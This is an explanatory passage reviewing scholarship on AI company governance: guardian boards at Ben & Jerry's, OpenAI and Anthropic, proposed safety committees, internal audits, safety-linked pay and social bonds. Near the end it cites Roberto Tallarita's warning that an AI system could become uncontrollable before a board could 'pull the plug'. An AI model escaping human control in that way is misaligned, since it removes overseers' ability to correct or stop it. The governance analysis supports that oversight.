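Fried and Reiter argue that directors chosen by a trust or foundation may do too much as well as too little. They call these directors "guardians" because the directors can override investors to protect a mission and answer to no one who can replace them.

Their main example is the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the two companies agreed to create an independent board that chose its own successors and could protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021, over Unilever's objections, that board announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Investors and several American states sold Unilever securities. In 2022, Unilever gave the licensee the permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. The board's decision had harmed investors and brought about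 the opposite of what the board wanted.

Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which nearly destroyed OpenAI. Some of its most safety-minded researchers later left to start competing firms.

Two cases are not enough to show how often guardians fail, and Altman's dismissal may not have been about safety. Ben & Jerry's worked under its arrangement for about two decades before the dispute. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that guardians might work well at other firms, and say they do not know whether OpenAI's arrangement is good for society. Fried has been an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

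They see an advantage in what they call Anthropic's "kill switch". As they described it in May 2026, before Anthropic sold shares to the public, a large enough majority of investors could change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not disclosed the required majority. The threat of removal might stop trustees from acting recklessly, but it also makes them less able to resist investors.

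Fried and Reiter expect that investors would not remove the trustees if humanity were really in danger. But in the launch example, waiting would cost shareholders an average of $1.5 billion to avoid a disaster that would probably never happen. Many investors could sincerely think that unreasonably cautious, even though waiting is better for society.

They also doubt that guardians at one or two companies would help much, because competitors would quickly take the opportunities those companies gave up. Engineers could carry an abandoned project to another firm or start their own. And OpenAI's directors have their own reason to keep profits growing, since the Foundation they run can spend its share of the company's value on causes they favor.

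### Proposals for stronger boards

Fan and Nguyen want state corporate law to require a safety committee at every AI startup. The committee would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, who would keep up with AI's risks with help from specialists inside and outside the company. It would recommend safety rules to the full board, hold managers to them, and order regular audits. Fan and Nguyen admit that this would be expensive for young companies but think the danger justifies the cost.

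Fan and Nguyen's proposal would add knowledge and independence, but the committee could only recommend rules, not block a launch. The bank results suggest that such a committee may have little effect by itself. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, which represents startup investors, could publish a list of candidates. The list could help companies find experts, but investors' representatives would then influence who was on it.

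Internal auditors could give such a committee better information. According to Gomez and colleagues, testing a model directly is the most expensive kind of audit and can delay a release, while reviewing how the company makes decisions is the cheapest. But that review can miss a dangerous model, because a company can follow every procedure and still release one.

Gomez and colleagues favor combining outside specialists with an in-house chief auditor. The specialists would be independent, while the chief auditor could see secrets that the company would not share with outsiders. They cite Schuett (2024), who warned that auditors may struggle to stay independent at fast-moving companies led by their founders. Reporting to the board gives an auditor little protection if the founder can replace the board.

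*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers tying employees' and managers' pay to safety. A developer could give them more shares if it met safety goals and fewer if an accident occurred. But someone would have to measure safety fairly. Such awards also usually pay out after about three years, and some dangers may take much longer to appear.

Rare disasters create another difficulty for this plan. Suppose a chief executive would earn $20 million from the launch in the example, and the launch has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster. Waiting would be the better financial choice only if the executive stood to lose more than $2 billion in that disaster. Few people have that much to lose, so pay could discourage frequent accidents much more easily than a rare catastrophe.

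The chapter also discusses bonds that a company need not repay if it meets its social goals. A developer could use the money to pay its staff in cash instead of shares, so they would have less to gain from a risky launch. But few investors may be willing to lend on those terms, given the enormous cost of developing AI. A commentary in Fortune (2026) similarly argues that each of OpenAI's successive legal structures gave way because the company needed so much capital.

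Other scholars doubt that any change to boards would be enough. The law professor Roberto Tallarita argued that only governments can regulate AI's catastrophic risks, according to Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023). He warned that if an AI system became uncontrollable, it would be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug". A review of his work in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, suggests that companies could instead write more specific contracts to protect society. It also warns that corporate lawyers owe loyalty to the clients who pay them, so the public may have no one to represent it in the negotiations.

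Lawmakers may not keep up with the technology, but they could require a committee with access to the test results to approve each major release, and leave the judgment about a particular model to its members. That would prevent managers from launching a model without the committee's knowledge. It would not bind foreign rivals or make the members care about people outside the company.
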